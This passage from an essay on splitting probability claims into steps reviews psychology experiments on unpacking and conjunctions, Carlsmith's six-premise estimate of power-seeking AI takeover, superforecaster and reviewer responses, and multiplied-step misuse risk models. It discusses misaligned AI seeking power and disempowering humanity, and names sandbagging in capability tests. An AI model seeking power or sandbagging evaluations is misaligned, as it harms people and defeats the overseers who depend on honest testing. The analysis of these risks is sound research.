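Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests. Different people applying a technique to the same argument should get similar results. The technique should also give similar results for different but acceptable arguments about the same system, which would test granularity directly. Systems that score higher should have fewer accidents, but this is hard to check because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

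With AI agents, researchers can compare scores with outcomes much sooner. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate whether an agent had completed a task, such as repairing software. A model divided the claim of success into subclaims meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient, and attached evidence from the record of the agent's actions. A model then estimated each subclaim separately, and the method multiplied the estimates.

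On about 2,100 attempts at tasks from three benchmarks, the product of the subclaim estimates was better calibrated (closer to actual success rates) than a direct estimate. It also beat a method in which the model reasoned about subclaims but gave only one overall number. The improvement therefore came from estimating the subclaims separately and combining the estimates, not from dividing the claim alone.

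This is direct evidence that the product rule can be useful even when its independence assumption holds only approximately. But King and colleagues note that models asked directly often substantially overestimate agents' chances of success, so multiplication may have helped partly by lowering estimates that were too high. It might not help an assessor who was already cautious. Each benchmark could also check automatically whether the agent had succeeded, whereas a developer claiming that a model cannot help cause a catastrophe has no comparable outcomes to check the claim against.

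## Experiments on judging events whole or in parts

The dispute over splitting claims is partly about psychology. Yudkowsky thinks that a long list of stages lowers people's estimates, while defenders of splitting think that people judging an undivided claim overlook ways it could be false. Psychologists have run experiments on both ideas since the 1960s, mostly with students but also with doctors, mechanics and rescue planners.

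Most of these experiments list ways an event could happen, any one of which would be enough. A smaller group splits an event into parts that must all happen. A safety claim can be split either way. A developer can write "the tests covered the right tasks, and the testers drew out the model's full ability", while a critic can write "the tests missed something, or the testers gave up too early". Each statement logically negates the other, but people tend to raise their estimate of failure when given a list of ways to fail, and to overestimate success when given a list of requirements.

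### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the main explanation of unpacking effects in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that H is true rather than its alternative A is H's share of the total support:

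P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose H can happen in two ways, H1 and H2. The theory then assumes that

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

Naming the two ways H could be true raises the support for H or leaves it the same, and judging each way separately can raise the total further. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give two reasons why naming the ways can raise support. A list may remind people of possibilities they had neglected, and it may make people give more weight to possibilities they already had in mind.

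Suppose an assessor gives "this model is harmless" a support of 9 and "this model is harmful" a support of 1. The assessor is then 90% confident that the model is harmless. If naming several kinds of harm doubles the support for "harmful" to 2, that confidence falls to 9/11, or 82%, even though there is no new evidence about the model.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes. People may have taken the mention of cancer as a hint that it was likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Everyone knew the number was random, but the average estimates across the digits still added up to more than 100%.

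*Support Theory* also reports that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate the probability of a single case. An assessor might therefore do better to ask how many of a hundred similar arguments would be wrong.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory in 1997. They described a criminal trial and asked one group how likely it was that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which is the same event, and gave a higher median estimate. Some of the first group had probably not thought of a hung jury. Naming two kinds of killer, an acquaintance or a stranger, also raised the judged probability of death by homicide. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich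 and Tversky had predicted this effect in three cases and found it in only two.

### Doctors and search planners

Experts show this effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

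In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave the case to medical students and asked half of them about the chance of survival in hospital and half about the chance of death there, the average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People therefore overestimate a specific possibility when its alternatives are lumped together, not whenever a question asks about it.

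Listing more possibilities can change decisions too. Among medical students who read about a patient with a fever and a headache, 32% recommended a brain scan when the description listed five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it listed only sinusitis.

Redelmeier and colleagues suggest unpacking the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to reduce overconfidence. Their results fit that advice but do not show that it makes estimates more accurate. The woman with abdominal pain was fictional, so there was no correct probability to compare with the estimates of 50% and 69%. The heart attack case could be checked against published survival figures, and every group's estimate was too high. An assessor who separately judges each way a safety claim could fail, then adds up the estimates, could overstate the risk for the same reason.

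Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, found a much smaller effect among 32 men trained to plan searches for missing people. They had helped plan an average of 26 searches each. Hill showed them a map and asked how likely it was that a lost hunter was inside a marked search area, and how likely that he had left it. Half the planners then estimated the probability for each of five segments of the area, and the other half for each of five ways out of it. All of them then answered the original questions again.

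Planners who had considered the five ways out raised their estimate that the hunter had left from 19% to 22%. Those who had considered the five segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%, and raised their confidence that he was inside from 81% to 85%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners shifted their estimates towards the possibility they had split into parts. More experienced planners were no less likely to do so.

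Confidence that the hunter was inside the area stayed at 78% even in the group that considered the ways out. The group's initial estimates for inside and outside had added up to only 97%, so they could raise the estimate for outside without lowering the one for inside. A safety assessor could likewise agree that failure looks more likely without lowering the estimate for success.

Hill gives some reason to think that planners usually underestimate the chance that someone has left the area. He says the most common reason a search takes too long is that the person has left the area and the planners were slow to look elsewhere.

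### Lists that lower the estimate

Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 162 students in Britain and the United States to judge events such as whether Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Some students saw the event described only in those general terms. Others saw a version that also named an example that fits the event well ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or badly ("horses or some other types of pets").

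Across all the events, the average estimate was 56% without an example, 57% with a typical one and 45% with an atypical one. Adding an example doesn't change which cases the description covers, since a child who hates horses also hates some type of pet. Other students studied a list of words that included the example before they answered the plain question. Their average estimate was 55% whether the example was typical or atypical, so the example made a difference only when it was part of the question.

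In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern, with typical examples having no effect on the estimate and atypical ones lowering it. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. The researchers suggest that people interpret a broad description by thinking of a few typical cases, and that unusual examples may replace those cases in their minds instead of adding to them.

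People also generally gave an event a higher probability when the examples listed for it were more diverse, in four experiments with 1,115 people that Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. In one question, an Italian businessman might visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or, with more diverse examples, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". A critic who names four variants of one prompting mistake may therefore raise less doubt than one who names four unrelated problems. A critic who names only far-fetched problems could make an assessor more confident.

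Printing a probability beside each item can also reverse the effect of a list. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. The participants then rated how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered slider, scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 when the text named one kind of flea and 61 when it named seven. It fell to 48 when the text named seven and gave each kind's share of the 58%.

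In another experiment, a drug caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. Adding a second protein that caused headaches in a further 0.001% made them seem less likely, even though it slightly raised the true risk. Karmarkar and Kupor think small numbers prompt people to think of reasons the outcome might not happen. A safety case that lists ten failure modes at 2% each might therefore reassure a board more than one that states the total risk. Printing the total as well may not help, because everyone in the flea experiment had read the total of 58%.

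### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people read these diagrams. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and a last branch for "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches.

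Another group of mechanics saw a tree with three main branches missing. They should have moved all the cases that belonged to those branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. Non-mechanics missed even more.

The researchers also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. For a safety argument, this suggests that giving a problem its own heading may matter more than describing it at length under another heading. Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over the result. A reviewer who is worried about sandbagging can split it into two items, while one who is not can fold it into "elicitation".

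Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three possible reasons why "all other" grows too little: people cannot think of the missing causes, they are unsure which causes belong in which branch, or they trust whoever drew the tree. Each reason would need a different remedy in a safety case. Other experts could help an assessor who can't think of the missing causes, but an assessor who trusts the developer's list too much needs a reason to doubt it.

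People may neglect unnamed alternatives most when the favoured claim looks strong. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each one was to be guilty. The five probabilities added up to more when the case file contained stronger evidence against every suspect. The proposed explanation is that someone who has a convincing suspect in mind considers the evidence against the others as a whole instead of one suspect at a time. Impressive test results could similarly lead an assessor to give little thought to the separate ways the tests might mislead.

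### Parts that must all happen

Experiments on conjunctions, events whose parts must all happen, are more directly relevant to multiplying the probabilities of subclaims. They consistently show that people overestimate the probability of a conjunction when they judge it as a whole.

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes an early result by Slovic. People chose between a gamble that paid out if a single event happened and one that paid out only if four separate events all happened. Slovic set the probabilities so that the two gambles were equally good. For example, a single event with a 1 in 16 chance is as likely as four independent events with even chances all happening. People were much more willing to play the gamble with four events. Splitting the event made it seem more likely because people saw four fairly probable steps and did not multiply the probabilities.

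*On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), by Bar-Hillel, likewise used choices between gambles. People judged the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probabilities of its components. They therefore overestimated the chance that several things would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one of them would.

Fischhoff used pictures of spinners because people can easily see how likely one spinner is to stop on black. Each question showed three spinners, and participants judged the chance that all three would stop on black. The correct answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the question. As a group, participants greatly overestimated these chances. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability for the spinner least likely to stop on black, and those who did still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

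The bias is not confined to artificial tasks like spinners. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with causally unrelated ones. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but every strategy led to overestimates.

One such strategy is averaging. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a formula that gives most of the weight to the less likely of two events:

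P(A and B) = 0.8 × (lower probability) + 0.2 × (higher probability)

Averaging this way gives 56% for two events at 50% and 80%, while multiplying gives 40%. An average can never be lower than the smallest probability it includes, so someone who averages will always overestimate a conjunction of independent, uncertain events. Averaging also explains why people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, as Carlson and Yates found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*. In fact, "A or B" is always at least as likely as either event.

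An assessor who averages four subclaims at 90% will be 90% confident that all of them are true, and will still be 90% confident after adding sixteen more at 90%, because averaging doesn't accumulate the small doubts about each one. This averaging is the best experimental support for the view that multiplying the subclaims' probabilities exposes overconfidence.

That support is limited because the subclaims of a safety argument may well fail together. The spinners were independent, so multiplying gave the right answer by design.

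The other limit is that people in these experiments could see the parts and made their mistake in combining them. An assessor who gives 85% probability to the undivided claim "this model cannot give attackers serious help" has not been shown any parts and may not be combining anything. The conjunction experiments are therefore good evidence that someone who has split a claim should calculate the combined probability instead of guessing it, but weaker evidence that the claim needed splitting.

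### Which estimates were closer to the truth

Most of this research checks whether people's estimates are consistent with one another. Nilsson and colleagues complained that hundreds of studies had examined conjunctions but almost none had compared people's estimates with the true probabilities. They made that comparison using boxes of marbles. Participants watched the computer draw marbles from each box, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once.

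In the first experiment, 29 students overestimated the chances for single boxes by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, and the chances for pairs by 17 or 18. Seeing more draws made them better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but did not reduce the overestimate. Students who gave inconsistent answers were no more likely to rate a pair above one of its parts. This is evidence against random error as the main cause of such mistakes, the type of explanation Costello and Watts favour.

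In the second experiment, 20 students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs, and 21 could not. Seeing the estimates cut the average overestimate from 20 points to 8. Some overestimation remained because about half of the students who saw their estimates still seemed to average them.

The published averages show roughly what would have happened if the students had used a calculator to multiply their estimates for single boxes. The four boxes contained 25%, 40%, 65% and 85% coloured marbles, and the students without reminders estimated 34%, 44%, 62% and 78% on average. Multiplying these averages for each of the six pairs of boxes gives a mean chance of 29% for drawing two coloured marbles, compared with a true mean of 27%. Multiplication would therefore have removed nearly all of the average bias, although individual students would still have made errors.

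The conditions were ideal for splitting because people had seen many draws from each box, their estimates for single boxes were nearly unbiased, and the draws were independent. Conditions were less ideal in King and colleagues' test with AI agents, but multiplying still improved on direct estimates. Splitting probably helped in both cases because the direct estimates were too high and the estimates of the parts were accurate enough.

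Fischhoff pointed out that splitting an event into steps involves a trade-off that depends on how likely the event is. People have little feel for very small probabilities, so it can help to replace a rare event with several more likely steps. But people are also bad at combining the steps' probabilities, which is a reason to leave the event whole. Having a computer do the multiplying mostly removes this second problem if the steps are independent. Splitting then helps with a route to harm that has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but much less with a safety claim at 90%.

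### The four-subclaim argument again

No one in these experiments was assessing the safety of an AI system, so applying the results to an inability argument is an inference. Naming ways the argument could fail, such as poor coverage, weak elicitation, sandbagging and wrongly graded answers, would most likely make an assessor more doubtful, but it is hard to predict by how much.

Support theory can be used to translate the experiments into a rough range. In its formula, the odds of an event are the support for it divided by the support for its alternative, so a list that doubles the support for the event also doubles its odds. The table applies the change in odds from each experiment to the odds that the safety claim is false, starting from the assessor's direct estimate of 85%.

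| Experiment | Estimate without and with the list | Confidence in the safety claim after a similar change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, three more diagnoses | 50% and 69% | 72% |
| Search planners, five ways out | 19% and 22% | 82% |
| Students, typical example | 56% and 57% | 84% |
| Students, untypical example | 56% and 45% | 90% |

Even the largest effect leaves the assessor 72% confident, above the 66% from multiplying four subclaims at 90%. If naming failures affects safety assessors about as much as it affected these groups, neglected possibilities would explain only part of the gap between 85% and 66%. The rest could come from overlapping doubts, or from the chance that the model is harmless even if a subclaim is false.

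Assessors will probably underestimate a vague entry for "other problems". Suppose an assessor would give 10 points of doubt to weak elicitation and another 10 to sandbagging if the list named them. If the developer leaves both out, "other" should grow by 20 points, but an assessor who behaves like the mechanics will add only about 10. The mechanics knew that the car would not start, so they had to assign the cases missing from "other" to another fault. A safety assessor does not start from a known failure, so the missing doubt can become confidence that the model is safe.

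The side-claim that there is no other way to give serious help has the same weakness, since it covers everything the argument does not name. But some people assign too much probability to "other", as Kaufman did in his cryonics estimate, and an assessor who has read about the fault-tree experiments could overcorrect and do the same. A safer remedy is to have someone who has not seen the developer's list write a second one, then count how many of its entries are missing from the developer's.

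The order of the questions may also matter. Hill's planners became more confident that the hunter was in the search area after considering the places inside it where he could be. By analogy, an assessor who has just read several reasons why a model is probably harmless may report more confidence in its safety than one who has just read several ways the tests could have gone wrong. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail. For a safety claim, that would mean listing the reasons for confidence and the ways the claim could fail in equal detail before asking anyone how confident they are.

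## AI risk forecasts built from multiplied steps

Since those experiments, which did not cover AI risk, forecasters have divided that question into steps too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take power from humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

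His argument has six premises about AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and are very good at tasks that bring power. Such a system is misaligned if flaws in its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. Each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true. A group of superforecasters finished estimating the same premises in May 2023. The table shows both sets of estimates with their running products.

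| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
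| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith reported his total as about 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising each of the first five estimates by only about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the product. Each premise is a step toward harm, so if multiplying them gives too low a figure, AI looks safer than it is.

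Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and accepted that all of it might apply to his estimate. He called his figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, and said he would add a percentage point or two. He also warned that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen.

To guard against these biases, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Merging therefore didn't raise his estimate, but he had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent, so this was hardly an independent test. The shorter version also drops the premise about incentives, so it should be at least as probable as the longer one. His estimate for it was half a percentage point lower, a difference small enough to be due to rounding.

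His own uncertainty was much larger than that. Using low or high estimates for the six premises gave totals ranging from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Twelve other people reviewed the report and gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The survey let them give an overall figure that differed from the product of their premise probabilities, which could have shown how multiplying affected their estimates. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises and an overall figure. For eight of them, the overall figure was within a percentage point of the product, probably because most had just multiplied. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave 65% overall although his prem probabilities multiply to 44%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, though part of the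 21-point gap may account for catastrophes that the premises leave out.

### The superforecasters' 1%

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to run the superforecaster study. The participants first answered on their own, using nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their judgements. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for final changes and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

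The median of the forecasters' overall probabilities was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the six medians. These figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent, because a median of products need not equal a product of medians. Suppose three people judge two steps. One gives 5% and 80%, another gives 80% and 5%, and the third gives 5% to both. The median for each step is 5%, and multiplying these medians gives 0.25%. But the three people's overall probabilities are 4%, 4% and 0.25%, so their median is 4%.

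This kind of gap appears when different people are sceptical about different steps. If the same people were always the most sceptical, the median person would be the same at every step and the two methods would agree. Some superforecasters may also have set their overall figure above the product of their own step estimates, as Kokotajlo did. The medians alone can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

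In an extra question, Good Judgment asked forecasters whether the product of their six probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises are true, and if so, in which direction. It explained that an argument with many premises might push estimates down, because forecasters might not condition properly or might avoid extreme probabilities. Carlsmith gave no tally of the answers when he announced the results.

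Even a full tally would be hard to interpret. The forecasters had already worked through the six premises, so they could no longer say what they would have thought without them, and they knew from the question which bias to look for. Asking half of them for a direct estimate before they saw any premises would have been a better test. Using the same event for both estimates was sound, because a direct estimate of any AI catastrophe would legitimately have been higher, since it covers more possibilities.

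The second part of the study has that problem. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if it does, out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these two medians gives 2.4%, which is more than twice the 1% from the six-premise survey and twelve times the product of that survey's medians.

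Yudkowsky would expect this from a question with fewer steps. However, the 6% covers 130 more years, and it isn't limited to catastrophes that satisfy all six premises. The two parts also define the AI systems differently, which is why the same group could give 80% to the first premise and only 40% to AGI by the same date. Any of these could produce a twofold difference.

The superforecasters' total was so low because of their estimates for the last three premises, not because they were reluctant to leave the middle of the scale. They gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave the last three 0.5%, against his 25%. Their 5% for disempowerment is far from the middle of the scale, and replacing it with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the product of the medians from 0.2% to 1.7%.

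It is harder to judge whether they conditioned properly on the earlier premises. The 5% assumes a world where misaligned AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who imagined that world as much like today's would give too low a figure, though a low figure could be reasonable for someone who expected such damage to frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith changed his view only a little in response, partly because he regarded the last premise as a question of ethics as much as of forecasting.

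### Dividing survival instead of catastrophe

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will get an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's estimate was close to the geometric mean of these two figures.

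Carlsmith's numbers don't fit that explanation very well. His six estimates have a geometric mean of about 61%, and the three in his shorter version have a geometric mean of about 36%, so he did not keep each step near 50%. He adjusted his estimates to the number of steps, as a coherent forecaster should. But he was checking the versions against each other, so the first one he wrote may have determined the answer for both.

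Soares also tried the comparison on himself. His estimates for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower total, then quickly assigned 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. About half of the fall came from lowering his estimate for the difficulty of alignment from 95% to 90%, and the rest from replacing one step at 95% with two at 95% each. This was a trial on one person who knew what he expected to find, but it shows that splitting premises can lower a forecaster's total even when he is trying to resist the effect.

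Soares objected mainly to which outcome was split into steps. Carlsmith had restated his argument as a list of ways the catastrophe might fail to happen. Soares replied that any one of these would be enough to prevent it, so the list still favours survival. With even odds at each of six points, it gives humanity a 63 in 64 chance. He thought survival requires several things to go right. For example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who approach the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

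The table shows how much this choice could matter for a forecaster whose evidence supports a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of survival, and who has the mild bias towards 50% used earlier, with a constant of 0.8. It gives the probability of catastrophe the forecaster reaches after they divide either catastrophe or survival into equally likely steps that must all happen.

| Outcome divided | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
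|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| Survival | 34% | 41% | 46% |

The evidence and the bias are the same in both rows. With six steps, the forecaster's answer more than doubles when survival, rather than catastrophe, is divided into steps. Soares recommended comparing a step-by-step account of catastrophe with a step-by-step account of survival, which would at least show the forecaster that the two answers disagree.

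Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three things on Soares's list. For instance, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival is 30% when at least one of the three is missing, the total chance is 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%, roughly twice the 22.5% product.

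In the published exchange, Carlsmith also argued that some claims have many parts. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, which people should judge by multiplying several small probabilities. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one factor links several premises, it should become a premise itself. For Silver's forecast, that premise might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

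For AI, Carlsmith suggested that the linking factors might be very rapid progress, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He doubted that the difficulty of alignment and the arrival date of powerful AI are linked in reality, but a forecaster who learned that Yudkowsky had been right about one might trust him more on the other. Carlsmith was also considering revising his fifth premise, whose conditional estimate may have been too low, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. He was less worried about missing routes to catastrophe, since he did not think those outside his premises made up more than half of the risk.

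Soares agreed that some arguments have many necessary parts and others have many alternatives. The remaining disagreement was over which kind the argument for AI risk is. Rules for combining probabilities can't settle that, because it depends on facts about AI.

Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, thought Carlsmith's framing encouraged people to ask the wrong question, namely whether some particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity. He wanted forecasters to think instead about "win conditions", stable situations in which nobody is likely to build such a system. He thought the premises as written made it hard to account properly for the number of companies and countries involved. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%, which someone picturing a single developer could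 easily miss.

Carlsmith objected that a forecast of good outcomes would have to cover too much, including people misusing well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems. Lifland's own six estimates multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's total, so the format evidently did not force him towards a low number. Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including those outside the six premises, at 35% to 40%.

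### The same premises without their conditions

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six premises and says in a footnote that he treats them as unconditional claims. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises in this form would give a badly wrong result, but the change is harmless for his purpose, which is to dispute the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power. If all six claims are true, the conclusion follows whether or not they are stated conditionally.

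It matters to a reader who puts probabilities on the restated premises. If we assume for simplicity that each premise can be true only when all the earlier ones are, the unconditional probabilities that match Carlsmith's estimates are the running products in his column of the table: 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The last figure is already the probability that all six premises are true. Multiplying all six figures gives 0.003%, or about 1 in 38,000, because it counts the doubt about the first premise six times, the doubt about the second five times, and so on.

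Thorstad was also the reviewer who gave the original argument a probability of 0.00002%. He gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth, and these two strong disagreements with Carlsmith account for nearly all of the result. It did not come from confusing the two kinds of estimate or from multiplying many middling estimates together.

### Misuse models with up to fourteen steps

Analysts who model AI misuse now routinely multiply the probabilities of separate steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a method from the organisation SaferAI as part of the small body of work the field builds on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies that method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting into a network or moving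 around inside it. The model of each attack leaves out any tactic that could fail without stopping the attack.

For one of the nine attacks, a ransomware attack on small companies, the researchers asked human experts how much AI would help. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached took part. For each of the model's ten parts, the specialists considered AI systems at five levels of ability. At each level they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Each round required 50 sets of figures per person. For the other eight attacks, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts, and had one human specialist look for implausible answers.

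On the ransomware attack, a language model's step probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the model's. In these risk models, who estimates the quantities may therefore matter more than the number of steps. Small errors in the step probabilities can still compound if they all go in the same direction. For example, lowering ten probabilities by 6% each would cut their product by 46%.

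Each of the experts' conditional estimates assumed only that the previous tactic had succeeded. The SaferAI researchers argue that this is enough because an attack fails if any tactic fails. Their argument also requires that success at the previous tactic guarantee success at all the earlier ones, as it would if an attacker had to complete them in order. But the researchers say that their order of tactics need not match the order of the attack.

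In the earlier example of four tests run by the same team, the correct conditional estimates rise from 89% to 97% and multiply to 79%. If each estimate assumed only the previous subclaim, the last three would all be 94% and the product would be 74%, which is too low. In a cyberattack, the shared cause might be the attacker's skill, and an expert who considers only the latest success will miss some of the evidence for that skill. The researchers do condition every step on the AI system's ability, which accounts for one shared cause.

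To save the experts' time, they did not ask for new estimates of any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This should limit the downward pull, because a reluctance to give high probabilities would distort the estimates most at these steps.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* justifies its level of detail by argument and gives rules for when to stop splitting. It does report one experiment on the review process. The researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. The expert was therefore paying attention and could spot a wrong number, but would not notice a bias shared with the original estimators. The methodology also uses many simulations to calculate how the experts' uncertainty affects the total. These can show how wide the range of answers is, but they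 cannot correct estimates that are all too low.

To test how the level of detail affects estimates, researchers would need to give two groups of experts the same attack, divided into a few broad steps for one group and many narrow steps for the other. Comparing existing models can't replace this test. The earlier study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a scenario with only three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, but it described a different attack.

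Models of biological attacks use the same arithmetic. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) breaks a language model's instructions into steps, predicts each step's chance of success from similar examples, and multiplies the probabilities. It reports that a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%. An error common to every step would change the product far more. If ten estimates are each 10% too low, their product is 65% too low.

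*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies the probabilities of the stages of a biological attack, and notes that AI may help with the stages that need information while physical stages remain very hard. The chance of a complete attack may therefore stay low, but the hard stages don't change how much AI increases that chance in relative terms. If AI raises the chance of success at each of two stages from 50% to 90%, the chance of a complete attack more than triples, whether the remaining stages have a combined chance of 50% or 1%.

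Many of these models are meant to estimate that ratio, the risk with AI divided by the risk without it, and splitting can affect the ratio differently from the risk itself. Suppose AI raises the true probability of each of three steps from 50% to 90%, which makes success 5.8 times as likely. An analyst with the mild bias used above would estimate a fivefold increase if they judged the steps separately, but only a fourfold increase if they judged all three as one. Splitting brings the estimate closer to the truth here because the bias does not affect the estimates at 50% and only slightly lowers those at 90%.

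### Waiting for outcomes

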